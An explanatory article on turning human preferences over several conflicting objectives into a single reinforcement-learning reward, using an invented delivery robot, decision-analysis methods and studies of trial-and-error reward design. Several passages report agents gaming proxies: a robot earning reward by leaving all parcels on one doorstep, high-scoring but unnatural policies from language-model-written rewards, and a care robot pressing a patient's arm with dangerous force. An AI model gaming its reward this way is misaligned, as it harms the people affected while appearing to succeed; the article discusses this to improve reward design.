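# Eliciting Reward Functions from Human Preferences over Several Objectives

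## The problem: many wishes, one reward

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts in an environment, receives a number after each action, and gradually changes its behaviour to increase the total. The rule that produces the numbers is the reward function, and usually a person writes it. Most tasks worth automating have several goals that conflict. People want a car to be quick and safe, or a reservoir to generate power, water the fields and never flood the town. Eliciting a reward function means finding out from people how they would trade such goals against one another, and turning their answers into the single score that training needs. The methods come largely from two older fields: multi-objective optimisation, which computes what trade-offs are possible, and decision analysis, which studies how to question people about what they want.

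### Why training needs one number

At each time step the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a reward. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses actions in each situation. A trajectory is one run, a sequence of states and actions, and the return is the total reward collected along it:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 1, the return is a plain sum of the rewards. The environment and the policy can be random, so training aims to maximize the expected return, which is the average over many runs.

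Most learning algorithms alternate between estimating how good the current policy is and improving it. This requires a way to tell which of any two policies is better, or whether they are equally good. Scoring each policy with a single number makes this possible, because any two numbers can be compared. The scores rank all policies in one order, with the best one (or several tied) at the top.

Researchers have long disagreed about whether one number can represent everything people want. Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis, which says that all goals can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of one scalar signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) works out the conditions that goals must meet for this to hold, rather than confirming or refuting it. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out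 that a reward function cannot express incomparability, the judgement that neither of two outcomes is better but that they are not equally good either. David Silver and colleagues had written that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, and that general methods built on it are preferable to specialised multi-objective ones. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) contests that preference. Whoever is right, a standard algorithm accepts only one number, so somebody has to decide how to turn the wishes into that number.

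### Several objectives at once

The alternative is to keep the objectives separate for as long as possible. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) sets out a formal model in which the agent receives a list of rewards at every step, one for each objective. Adding up each entry over a run gives a return vector instead of a single return.

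Take an invented delivery robot that works on the pavements of a town. Its operator wants many deliveries and few near misses with pedestrians. An episode is one working day, without discounting, and five candidate policies give the same results every day:

| Policy | Deliveries per day | Near misses per day |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 10 |
| B | 46 | 5 |
| C | 36 | 3 |
| D | 30 | 1 |
| E | 40 | 6 |

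Near misses are bad, so they enter the return vector with a minus sign, which makes higher values better in both entries. Policy A's return vector is (50, −10).

One return vector Pareto-dominates another (after the economist Vilfredo Pareto) if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. B dominates E because it makes six more deliveries and has one fewer near miss. Nobody who shares the operator's two wishes has a reason to run E, however much or little they care about safety. Among the other four, each reduction in near misses also reduces deliveries: moving from A to B removes 5 near misses but loses 4 deliveries, moving from B to C removes 2 but loses 10, and moving from C to D removes 2 but loses 6. A, B, C and D therefore form the Pareto front, the set of return vectors that no other available vector dominates. Dominance is only a partial order, so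 it ranks B above E, but ranking A against D requires information about which objective matters more.

That information takes the form of a utility function, a rule that turns a return vector into one number expressing how much a person likes it. The simplest is the weighted sum, which multiplies each objective by a fixed weight and adds the results. Only the ratio of the weights affects the ranking, so for the robot a single number k is enough:

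utility = deliveries − k × near misses

The number k is an exchange rate. It states how many deliveries a person would give up to avoid one near miss. Four values of k give these utilities:

| Policy | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **45** | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| B | 43.5 | **41** | **31** | 21 |
| C | 34.5 | 33 | 27 | 21 |
| D | 29.5 | 29 | 27 | **25** |
| E | 37 | 34 | 22 | 10 |

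The weighted sum is popular partly because an ordinary single-reward algorithm can optimize it. A designer can give the agent a reward of 1 for each delivery and −k for each near miss as it happens, and the day's return then equals the utility.

### Guess, train, look, adjust

In practice, designers have mostly set k by trial and error rather than by asking anyone for it. Hayes and colleagues describe the usual routine, in which an engineer assigns rewards and penalties to events, trains the agent, watches its behaviour, and adjusts the numbers if it is unsatisfactory. Suppose the robot's engineer starts at k = 0.5 and training always finds the best of the five policies for the chosen k. The result is A, with ten near misses a day. Raising k to 1 gives B. The engineer wants an even safer policy and raises k to 3, but gets B again. Raising k to 5 gives D, with a third fewer deliveries. The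 engineer never sees C because no value of k makes it the best policy.

The jump is typical of the method. Mone, Osika and colleagues (2026), in *Objective-Behavior Alignment*, warn that small changes in the weights can produce drastically different policies. Hayes and colleagues similarly note that doubling the reward for power output generally does not double the power. They call the process semi-blind because the engineer sees only the policies that the guessed weights produce, and an acceptable one may still be far from the best. They cite two studies of a wet clutch, which must engage quickly and smoothly. The first used a single hand-made reward and achieved acceptable control; the second tried several utility functions and found better policies.

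They also object that an engineer who picks the weights is making a decision that belongs to the government that runs the reservoir or the people living below it. A single-objective agent is also hard to question. If asked why it smashed a vase, a household robot trained on a single score can report only that swerving would have lowered the score by 3.451, whereas one with separate objectives could report that swerving would have raised the chance of hitting the dog by half a percentage point. They add that some preferences cannot be expressed as a sum of rewards, and that a single-objective agent needs retraining when people change their minds.

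In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars, chose 10 for close study and corresponded with authors about their methods. For 8 publications, the authors described how they had arrived at their reward. In every case, they had written a weighted sum, then tuned the weights or revised the terms by trial and error until the algorithm learned a satisfactory policy. This is a small sample from one field, but conversations with other researchers led Knox and colleagues to suspect that trial-and-error reward design is common in other fields too.

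Knox and colleagues also calculated the trade-offs implied by the finished rewards. For nine of the ten papers, they could estimate the return of a car that crashes halfway to its destination and of one that stays parked. The crash had the higher return in seven of the nine. They then added a drive that arrives safely, to calculate how often a car could crash before staying parked scored better. Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as a rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 and still score better than a parked car. One of the nine rewards came from a racing game, where the comparison is unfair. One argument for low penalties is that a high penalty may teach a car that still drives badly never to move. Knox and colleagues answer that a designer can start with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves.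 The low penalties make sense if the weights reflect what got a particular algorithm to drive, but they are hopeless as a measure of what anyone would give up to avoid a collision.

In their 2023 conference paper *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues studied how people tune reward functions. Of the 24 expert practitioners they surveyed, 92% had used trial and error to design their most recent reward function. Their experiments used a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent has 200 steps, becomes thirsty at random, and can eat only when it is not thirsty. Its true score is the number of steps it spends without hunger. The designer sets four reward numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

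In the computational part, Booth and colleagues tested 5,196 such rewards, training ten agents on each in every setting. When they changed a technical setting such as the discount factor or the learning rate (the size of each update), the new ranking of the rewards was nearly unrelated to the old one. Rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, lay between 0.04 and 0.12. Agents trained on one reward averaged a total of between 5,000 and 20,000 fed steps over training with a discount factor of 0.99, and between 87,000 and 102,000 with 0.8. A smaller comparison, of 107 rewards under four learning algorithms, gave correlations from −0.08 to 0.25. A reward tuned with one algorithm may therefore work poorly with another, which the researchers call overfitting a reward.

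In a user study, thirty participants from four American universities, most of them doctoral students, each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. They tried 4.1 different rewards on average. With food and water in neighbouring corners, 83% submitted a reward whose best policy was also best by the true score. With food and water in opposite corners, only 47% did, and the rest failed to encode the task. Twenty-two participants tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easier layout. Of these, 15 (68%) had also tried a reward that did clearly better than their final choice under at least one of three standard algorithms.

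The transcripts suggest why. Most participants (83%) rated each of the four conditions by how good it seemed, and gave little thought to how the rewards would add up over 200 steps. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, −1 for being both, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 0.3 for being only hungry. The best policy under that reward is to stand at the water and drink forever, collecting 0.3 a step and never eating, even though the values look sensible.

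The study used one toy world, and seven of its thirty "experts" were advanced undergraduates. But in one respect its task was easier than real work, since it had a single goal and a known true score. The designer of the delivery robot has two goals and no agreed score to check against, because the exchange rate between the goals is missing.

Both studies are some years old, but papers from 2026 still describe the practice as common. Mone and colleagues call choosing weights by trial and error "a nearly universal strategy among expert practitioners". *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) says that most practitioners work this way, and *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) says the same of experts. These claims rely heavily on the two earlier studies rather than new counts. Language models now do some of this trial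 and error. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a language model writes the reward as code, trains a policy on it, and revises the code based on the results. Most of these rewards are still weighted sums, and later rounds mainly adjust the coefficients. High scores did not guarantee the intended behaviour. In simulated tasks for human-shaped robots, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and the study's two raters judged all nine unnatural. A simulated care robot scored well at scratching an itch but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with over three kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain.

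### When to ask

A designer can ask people for k instead of guessing it, or ask for any other information that would settle the choice. The designer can ask before optimising, after computing the trade-offs, or during the search.

Asking before training takes the least computing time. The operator states an exchange rate, and one training run produces one policy. But the operator answers without knowing which policies are possible. Someone who says that avoiding a near miss is worth five deliveries may be dismayed to get D, and might have settled for B after seeing the table.

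When asking after training, the designer first trains a set of policies along the Pareto front, then lets the operator choose among A, B, C and D as real options. In *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making*, Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues (2018) tried this approach on traffic regulation with the city of Amsterdam. They start from the observation that users typically cannot state their preferences directly but find it natural to compare two options. The set also remains useful if preferences shift later, say with a change of government, because another policy is already available. But the front may be very large or even infinite, so computing it can take a lot of processing time, and choosing from it can still take many questions.

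The search alternates between training policies and asking the operator about them. The system might train policies A and D, ask which the operator prefers, and then search near that one. This avoids work on policies nobody would pick. But people have to be available during training, and a careless early answer can send the search in the wrong direction.

A team does the same work no matter when it asks people about their preferences. It chooses the objectives and a measure for each, decides how they may combine, computes the trade-offs the agent can achieve, questions people, builds a reward from their answers, and checks both the reward and the policy trained on it. A team that asks before optimising questions people before it computes the trade-offs.

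## Choosing the objectives and making them measurable

The delivery robot's operator starts with two objectives and a count for each, but most designers start with only a description of the task and a few wishes. They have to turn these into a short list of reward features, the quantities that make up the reward and that software can measure at each step.

### Asking why

Decision analysts have a method for choosing objectives. In *Value-Focused Thinking*, a column for oil and gas engineers, Keeney describes a process in which people first write down everything they care about, phrasing each item as a verb and an object ("avoid pollution of the aquifer"). He objects to the usual order, in which people collect some alternatives and then ask what is good or bad about each. An engineer who tunes a reward by watching trained policies works in that usual order. Once people have a list, they ask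 why they care about each item. An item that matters only because it leads to something else is a means, and one that matters for its own sake is an end, which Keeney calls a fundamental objective. In his pipeline example, following safety procedures matters because it leads to sound construction, which matters because it prevents accidents. Accidents matter because they kill people, damage the environment and cost money, so only lives, the environment and money are ends.

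Shi and Knox apply the method to driving:

| First wish | End | Measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid traffic, avoid construction | Minimise time | Trip duration in seconds |
| Avoid tolls, take fuel-efficient routes | Minimise cost | Trip cost in dollars |
| Drive safely | Minimise collisions | Peak acceleration, or jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes) |
| Drive smoothly | Minimise passenger discomfort | Passenger satisfaction |

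Someone who wants to avoid traffic and construction sites will probably say, when asked why, that they make the trip longer, so both wishes become "minimise time". This changes what the car learns, because a car penalised for traffic can take a forty-minute detour around a ten-minute jam that a car penalised for time could wait out. Asking why can also reveal a different goal, as with a passenger who hates traffic because the stopping and starting makes them ill.

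The questions could go on forever, since people want short trips for the sake of something else. A summary of Keeney's book *Value-Focused Thinking* gives the rule that they should stop at an end only if the decision at hand includes all the actions that could affect it. A car's driving largely determines how long a trip takes, but it has little effect on whether the passenger has a happy life. A designer also can't look up which wishes are ends, because people differ. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, point out that some students want knowledge only for the salary it brings and others enjoy having it.

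Keeney keeps means out of the evaluation because including them counts the same benefit twice. A learning agent might also pursue the means in ways that harm the end. Knox and colleagues judged that 13 of the 19 driving papers they reviewed rewarded means, such as staying near the centre of the lane, overtaking, or not changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Ends can conflict too, as when rewarding fuel savings discourages the burst of acceleration that avoids a crash. But with the right weights, giving up some of one end for another improves the overall result, whereas an agent can improve on a means while making the overall result worse.

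Rewards for ends alone, however, often arrive too rarely for an agent to learn from. Selder, Kristensson and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction*, trained over 500 policies to move a simulated human arm in tasks such as pressing the correct button. Their reward combined a bonus for success, a penalty for the finger's distance from the target and a penalty for effort. The distance term is a means to success, and it proved essential for guiding the movement. A designer may therefore need such terms to get training started, but should keep them off the list of objectives, because nobody can say how many deliveries a shorter distance to the next doorstep is worth.

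### From ends to measurements

Shi and Knox's paper, from August 2026, is a formal proposal with proofs but no experiments or user study, so nobody yet knows whether non-experts can follow the procedure or whether it leads to better rewards. The procedure's first step ends with the measurements in the table, which they call outcome variables. A set of outcome variables captures an end if some calculation on them approximates that end well enough, which the designer has to judge. The last step, after the features are settled, is to fit weights by asking people to compare outcomes.

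Their examples show that this judgement is hard. Peak acceleration is a doubtful measure of collisions because a car that brakes hard to avoid a child can score worse than one that hits the child and barely slows down. Passenger satisfaction is closer to what people want, but passengers can't be surveyed in a simulator because there are none.

Shi and Knox offer remedies for three problems. A goal that has no measure can be split into more concrete parts that do. A measure that is unavailable during training can be replaced with one of its causes. If an agent could game a measure, others can be added so that scoring well on all of them requires something close to the real goal.

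### Choosing a cheap set that covers the rest

The list is now usually too long, and some items cost a lot to measure. Shi and Knox's second step draws the outcome variables as a graph, with an arrow from each cause to its effects, and looks for the cheapest set that accounts for the variables people care about. Take the delivery robot, with invented costs in thousands of euros:

| Variable | Cost of measuring it | Direct causes |
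|---|---|---|
| Speed | 1 | none in the graph |
| Crowding on the route | 4 | none in the graph |
| Deliveries | 1 | speed, crowding |
| Near misses | 3 | speed, crowding |
| Injuries | 20 | near misses |

The operator cares about deliveries and injuries. Injuries are hard to measure because they are so rare that the operator would have to run the robot for years to count enough of them.

A variable counts as covered if the team measures it, or if it has causes in the graph and all its direct causes are covered. Shi and Knox prove that this is the same as blocking every path of arrows from a variable without causes to a variable the operator cares about. Here there are four such paths:

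- speed → deliveries
- crowding → deliveries
- speed → near misses → injuries
- crowding → near misses → injuries

Three sets block all four with no unnecessary member. The cheapest is deliveries and near misses, which costs 4. Speed and crowding cost 5, and deliveries and injuries cost 21.

Listing every set is impractical for large graphs, but the problem is equivalent to finding a minimum cut, for which fast algorithms exist. Each variable is like a pipe whose capacity equals its cost, and each arrow is like a joint that lets through any amount. Water enters at speed and crowding and leaves at deliveries and injuries. One unit can flow from speed through near misses to injuries, one from crowding to deliveries, and two from crowding through near misses to injuries. These four units fill the pipes for deliveries and near misses. Any cover must block all four units, so it must cost at least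 4.

The method has returned the operator's original two objectives and shown that one of them, avoiding near misses, is a means to what the operator wants, which is that nobody gets hurt. Near misses stand in for injuries because they happen often enough for a robot to learn from. That substitution seems sensible, but the same rule permits much worse ones. Suppose the town starts publishing pedestrian counts, and the cost of measuring crowding falls from 4 to 2. Speed and crowding together now cost 3, so the method picks them and drops both deliveries and near misses from the reward.

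Shi and Knox state outright that this assumes measuring a cause can substitute for measuring its effects. That assumption fails for the robot. The operator has an opinion about deliveries and near misses but not about speed itself, because whether a faster robot is better depends on how many near misses the extra speed causes. That number depends on the pavement, so asking the operator for a weight on speed means asking them to guess it. Near misses also happen when the robot moves fast in a crowd, and a weighted sum of speed and crowding cannot express that combination. If the reward increases with speed and decreases with every minute spent in a crowd, the robot does best by hurrying through crowds. The graph also leaves out other causes that the robot can change, such as how sharply it swerves.

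A team can measure a cause in place of its effect when the cause nearly determines the effect and influences nothing else people care about. Before doing so, the team can ask whether the agent could make the effect worse without changing the measured cause. The earlier advice from Knox and colleagues, to specify how to measure outcomes rather than how to achieve them, supports the same caution. Knox is an author of both papers, and the newer one does not resolve the tension between them.

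### How a bad list shows

Double counting gives an objective more weight than anyone intended. Suppose the operator's exchange rate is k = 3, which makes B the best policy. A colleague then adds a penalty worth two deliveries for each emergency stop, and the robot makes one emergency stop per near miss. The total penalty for a near miss is now five deliveries, so training produces D, which makes 16 fewer deliveries a day than B.

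Deleting one of the two terms does not always solve the problem. Knox and colleagues describe a car with a penalty for collisions and another for repair costs. Both penalise damage to the car, but the first also covers harm to other people and the second also covers wear from rough driving. They therefore take the car's damage out of the collision penalty and leave it under repairs. *Multi-criteria analysis*, a manual for British public servants, includes a test for overlap, which is whether a difference on one criterion still matters when two options are identical on every other. The operator might compare two days with the same deliveries and near misses, one of which had more emergency stops. If they do not mind the extra stops, the term for emergency stops should be removed. Otherwise, their reason (perhaps that sudden stops damage the parcels) is an objective missing from the list.

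When a policy games a proxy, its score rises but the people affected get no benefit. For example, if the software records a delivery whenever a parcel leaves the compartment, a robot can earn a full day's reward by leaving all its parcels on one doorstep. Adding more proxies, as Shi and Knox suggest, makes gaming harder but can cause double counting again, so proxies for the same goal have to share its weight. If a measure is missing in training, the omission becomes apparent later, when a policy that did well in the simulator annoys its first real passengers.

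An objective that nobody named is harder to notice, because the reward doesn't change when the agent sacrifices it. According to the manual, a team can drop a criterion if all the options do equally well on it, but options that appear later may not. Training keeps producing new options. Even if policies A to E all deliver every parcel intact, a reward that ignores breakages could still lead to a sixth policy that throws parcels.

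People forget many of their own objectives. In their first study, Bond and colleagues asked MBA students to list the objectives relevant to choosing a business school, a decision they had all recently made. The students then saw a master list of 28 objectives, ticked the relevant ones and matched them to their own lists. The 62 students who completed the task correctly ticked 13.6 objectives on average, including 7.6 they had not listed themselves. For 71%, at least one of their five most important objectives was missing from their own list, and 10% had missed the most important one. A master list may tempt people to tick things they hardly care about, and some students seem to have done so. Objectives they had not listed made up 56% of everything ticked and a smaller share of the top five, though that share was still 28%.

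Based on such results, Keeney advises each person to list their objectives alone, because members of a group anchor on one another's ideas. They should then try to double the list's length and check real and imaginary alternatives, constraints and mission statements for objectives they missed. An interviewer makes this easier, and Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, use language models as both interviewer and interviewee.

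### Testing whether trade-offs stay put

Before anyone asks for weights, the objectives must also pass a test for preferential independence, which means that the trade-off people make between two objectives does not depend on the level of a third. A weighted sum assumes this, because it keeps the exchange rate between two objectives the same whatever happens to the others. In the manual's example, a trifle fails the test. How much more custard a person wants depends on how much sponge and jelly there is, so adding up the ingredients will not predict which trifle they like best.

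To test the robot's operator, add broken parcels as a third objective and ask the same question twice:

*Policy B makes 46 deliveries with 5 near misses, and policy D makes 30 with 1. If every parcel arrives intact under both, which do you prefer? If half the parcels arrive broken under both, which do you prefer?*

An operator who would give up three intact parcels to avoid a near miss prefers B in the first case, by 31 to 27. In the second case, B delivers only 23 intact parcels and D delivers 15, so the operator prefers D, by 12 to 8. The breakages are the same for both policies, yet they reverse the choice, so no fixed weights on deliveries, near misses and breakages can represent this person's preferences. With many objectives, the team needs to test only a chain of overlapping pairs (the first and second objectives, the second and third, and so on).

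The manual suggests two simple repairs. One is to merge the objectives that interfere with each other. This solves the problem here, because the exchange rate is three in both cases if the robot counts only parcels that arrive intact. The other is to set a minimum standard, such as at most one broken parcel in a hundred, and reject every policy that doesn't meet it. Breakages then vary too little to affect the other trade-off. If neither repair works, the objectives need a more complicated formula than a sum.

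### What the interviews involve

Bergup, Finke and colleagues (2026), in *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives*, went through these steps with real people. They asked how Ruhr University Bochum, which uses about as much energy as 12,000 German households, should meet its energy needs in 2045 without fossil fuels. The interviews would look much the same for a reward function, although this study involved no learning agent.

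In the first round, the researchers interviewed 16 people individually, including university managers, building staff, students, employees, and representatives of the state agency that owns the buildings, utility companies and a climate group. Each person brainstormed objectives using a master list, which the researchers had compiled from earlier studies and the university's publications and kept revising during the interviews. The result was 11 measures in five groups. Some are plain quantities, such as annual investment costs. The researchers measured disruption to campus life by the number of truck journeys per year, and regulatory burden by an expert's score from 1 to 7.

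Twelve people returned for the second round. The others dropped out mainly for lack of time. Two of the twelve answered jointly, so there were 11 sets of preferences, none of them from the utility companies. The interviewers asked how much weight each objective should get, how much an improvement was worth at different points on a scale, and how far a good result on one objective could make up for a bad one on another.

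The participants' answers gave reason to reconsider the list of objectives. One participant gave no weight to having diverse energy sources, because more technologies would need more staff. Another thought diverse sources were not enough without diverse suppliers. Some did not mind fluctuating electricity prices as long as the campus could manage them. By Keeney's test, diversity and stable prices look like means to a secure and affordable supply. Another participant declined to weight the environmental measures, saying that long experience in the field made it hard to generalise from them. Several people had said technical reliability was important, but the energy model could not represent it, so the ranking of the 691 possible energy systems left it out.

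The participants also largely rejected a weighted sum. Bergup and colleagues had presented hypothetical alternatives as a simplified test of preferential independence, and they responded to the answers with a different formula:

value = (w₁v₁^γ + w₂v₂^γ + …)^(1/γ)

Each v is a score between 0 and 1 on one measure, and each w is its weight. With γ = 1 this is a weighted sum. They chose γ = 0.2, which makes a very low score on any measure hard to compensate for. The outer exponent, here 5, does not change the order of the alternatives, so the formula ranks them as the sum inside the brackets does. In that sum, the trade-off between two measures does not depend on a third. The fitted formula therefore satisfies preferential independence, even though the participants rejected adding up the original scores.

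*Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions* (2022) explains that the standard techniques for assessing an additive function assume mutual preferential independence and two further conditions, difference independence and difference consistency, which concern how strongly people prefer one thing to another. When someone objects that their objectives cannot just be added up, the interviewer should find out which condition fails. The list of objectives needs to be revised if a third objective changes the trade-off between two others. If a bad result matters more to the person than the scale allows for, the list can stay the same but the scale has to be reshaped.

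## Deciding how the objectives combine

Once a team has listed its objectives, it must choose what kind of utility function to use. This choice comes before the interviews because it determines whether to ask people for an exchange rate, a limit or an order of priority. It also restricts which policies training can produce, however carefully people answer.

### Four kinds of utility function

Write d for the robot's deliveries in a day and n for its near misses. Depending on the utility function, any of the four policies on the Pareto front can come out best:

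| Kind | Utility for the robot | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | d − kn | A, B or D, depending on k |
| Cap | d − 10 × (near misses above three) | C |
| Strict priority | fewest near misses; deliveries only break ties | D |
| Worst shortfall | the lower of two scores, one for d and one for n | B |

The weighted sum is the easiest to explain and train on, but it assumes that a large enough gain on one objective makes up for any loss on another. Under this assumption, with k = 3, the operator would accept the tenth near miss of a day as readily as the first in exchange for four more deliveries.

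A cap suits limits that come from a law, a contract or a safety standard. In the table, each near miss above three counts the same as ten lost deliveries, which gives A to E utilities of −20, 26, 36, 30 and 10. Any penalty larger than five deliveries per near miss makes C the best. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) defines a strict version with no penalty to set. It ranks every policy that meets the limit above every policy that doesn't. It ranks those that meet the limit by the other objective, and those that miss it by how close they come. This puts the robot's policies in the order C, D, B, E, A. The drawback of a cap is that it gives no credit for doing better than the limit, so D's single near miss counts the same as C's three.

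A strict priority order only requires people to rank the objectives. It suits goals they would never trade away, but the lower objectives matter only when policies tie on the higher ones, and measured averages almost never tie exactly. An operator who ranks avoiding near misses first gets policy D. If the candidates included a policy that kept the robot in the depot, the operator would get that one instead.

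Utility functions based on the worst shortfall are common where fairness matters. Deschamps, Chaput and Matignon, in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning*, imagine a delivery company that must not neglect either of its two large clients. Its utility is the smaller of the two clients' delivery counts, so extra deliveries to the better-served client add nothing. Comparing deliveries with near misses in this way requires a common scale. Suppose each objective scores 0 at its worst value on the Pareto front and 1 at its best. B then scores 0.80 for deliveries and 0.56 for near misses, and it wins because its lower score is higher than C's (0.30) and those of A and D (both 0). The result depends on the scale, and measuring shortfalls from a target set by the operator can make C the winner.

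### When a weighted sum fits

Keeney and Howard Raiffa's textbook *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976) sets out when adding up objectives is legitimate. The test for preferential independence concerns outcomes that are certain. For uncertain outcomes there is a stronger condition, additive independence. It holds if a person choosing between gambles cares only about the chances of each result on each objective, and not about which results occur together. The operator can test it with one question:

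*One robot has an even chance of a day with 50 deliveries and 1 near miss or a day with 30 deliveries and 10 near misses. Another has an even chance of 50 deliveries with 10 near misses or 30 deliveries with 1. Which do you prefer?*

Both robots have the same chances of 50 and 30 deliveries, and the same chances of 1 and 10 near misses. If the operator's utility is a sum of one term per objective, they must be indifferent between the two robots. If they prefer the second robot because it never has a day with both 30 deliveries and 10 near misses, their utility can't be written as such a sum.

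Even an operator who is indifferent in the gamble test may not want a weighted sum, because a weighted sum also requires each term to be linear, so that the tenth near miss matters exactly as much as the first. The cap in the table passes the gamble test but is not linear, since the third near miss carries no penalty and the fourth carries a penalty equal to ten deliveries. Linear terms are a good approximation if each unit has a fixed price, such as a repair bill, or if the policies differ so little that a smooth curve is nearly straight between them.

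Skalse and Abate draw a parallel with a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 about combining the preferences of a group. With objectives in place of people, the theorem is that if someone judges gambles by their expected utility, and is indifferent between any two gambles that give the same average on every objective, then their utility must be a weighted sum of the objectives. Harsanyi assumed a finite number of outcomes and considered every possible gamble over them. In reinforcement learning, there can be infinitely many runs, and the only gambles available are those that some policy produces, so Skalse and Abate had to prove their own version.

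For the operator, this depends on whether anything besides the averages matters. If the company pays a fixed sum for each near miss, only the averages matter. If the town will withdraw the robot's permit after any day with more than three near misses, the operator also cares how they are distributed across days, so a weighted sum is the wrong function.

### Why no weight selects C

Under the weighted sum, A and B tie at k = 0.8, because moving from A to B gives up 4 deliveries to avoid 5 near misses. B and D tie at k = 4, because moving from B to D gives up 16 deliveries to avoid 4 near misses. A is therefore best when k is below 0.8, B when k is between 0.8 and 4, and D when k is above 4. C beats B only if k is above 5, and beats D only if k is below 3. No value of k meets both conditions, so C is never best, although it is on the Pareto front.

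A graph with near misses on the horizontal axis and deliveries on the vertical axis shows why. Points with equal utility lie on a straight line that rises by k deliveries for each near miss. The best policy is the last point this line touches as it slides upwards with its slope fixed. At 3 near misses, the line from D to B is at 38 deliveries, and C is just below it at 36. Whatever its slope, the sliding line passes C before it has passed both B and D, so C is never the best policy. The cap can select C because its lines of equal utility bend, being flat up to three near misses and steep beyond.

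Someone who wants as many deliveries as possible with at most three near misses each day wants C. If an interviewer asks this person for an exchange rate, they may well give one, say 3.5 or 4.5. Training then produces B, which breaks the limit, or D, which makes six fewer deliveries a day than C. More careful questions about k would not help.

*Thinking in Trade-Offs* (Röpke, 2026) gives a similar example with traffic lights. One setting causes a delay of 10 minutes and scores 9 for safety, a second causes 8 minutes and scores 7, and a third causes 9 minutes and scores 7.5. None dominates another. But using the first two settings half the time each gives an average delay of 9 minutes and an average safety score of 8, which beats the third. The settings that no such mixture beats form what Röpke calls the convex coverage set, and someone who combines the objectives in a weighted sum needs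 to consider only these.

### Judging the average or judging each day

The robot can mix policies too. If it runs B and D on alternate days, it averages 38 deliveries and 3 near misses, two more deliveries than C for the same number of near misses. But every second day it has five near misses and breaks the daily cap. Whether this is an improvement on C depends on when the utility function comes in. With G for the return vector of one run, u for the utility function and E for the average over runs, there are two possibilities:

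- utility of the average: u(E[G])
- average utility: E[u(G)]

The literature calls the utility of the average return "scalarised expected returns" and the average utility "expected scalarised returns". Let u be the cap from the table. Alternating between B and D averages exactly three near misses, so the utility of its average is 38, above C's 36. Its average utility is 28, halfway between B's 26 and D's 30 and below C's 36. With a weighted sum, both calculations always give the same result, which is another reason weighted sums are popular.

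Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, match these criteria to kinds of decision. A company that processes many videos every day cares about its average power use, throughput and delay, so it should use the utility of the average. A patient goes through a treatment only once and never experiences the average outcome, so the average utility is the right criterion. They add a third option, applying the utility function at every step and summing the results. This suits collisions in driving, because injuries rise steeply with the force of an impact and many gentle bumps do less harm than one violent crash. By the same reasoning, an operator who answers for yearly accident statistics can accept alternating B and D, while one whose permit depends on every day should choose C.

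Choosing the wrong criterion can defeat the purpose of the utility function. Deschamps and colleagues point out that the company with two clients could serve only one of them in each episode and switch between them. The average would look fair, but a client left without deliveries for a whole episode might end the contract. *AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) reports this behaviour in a simulated taxi serving two groups of passengers, with a utility function that rewarded balance. The taxi served both groups within each episode when trained on average utility, but picked one group at random and served only that group when trained on the utility of the average. In a second task, navigating towards three goals, the utility of the average led to higher average returns but much larger differences between runs.

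Some decisions need several criteria at once. In an example by Mertens and colleagues, three workers can rotate over 30 days among three jobs that involve toxic substances. The dose depends on the job and the worker's skill, and harm rises steeply at around 25 units in a day or 400 in a month. Training that judged each day separately tended to keep the most skilled worker on the most toxic job. By the example's figures, that worker would receive about 17.5 units a day, under the daily threshold, but 525 a month, well over the monthly one. Training that judged each month as a whole led to a rotation that kept everyone near 400 but sometimes exceeded the daily threshold. Training on the long-run average, or on a combination of all three criteria, protected the two more experienced workers and sacrificed the third. This is one invented problem, with three training runs per method and a heuristic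 search for the combination, so it shows only that the criteria can disagree and that adding up utilities across people can make it optimal to sacrifice one of them.

An operator who cares only about averages can let the robot choose its policy at random each morning. C then drops off the Pareto front, because mixtures of B and D dominate it. *SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) describes conditions under which weights reach every point on the front: policies can randomise, each state comes up often enough, and training penalises departures from a reference policy. The penalty gives each weight exactly one best policy. Without it, B, D and every mixture of them tie at k = 4, so the weight alone cannot determine how often to run each. Deschamps and colleagues caution that random policies can be ethically questionable or impossible in fields that need strong guarantees, such as medicine.

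### What a single reward can express

The weighted sum of deliveries and near misses is only one possible reward. A designer could also reward particular actions in particular places, so some other reward might still produce C. Several theorems establish the limits of this freedom for Markov rewards, which depend only on the current state and action.

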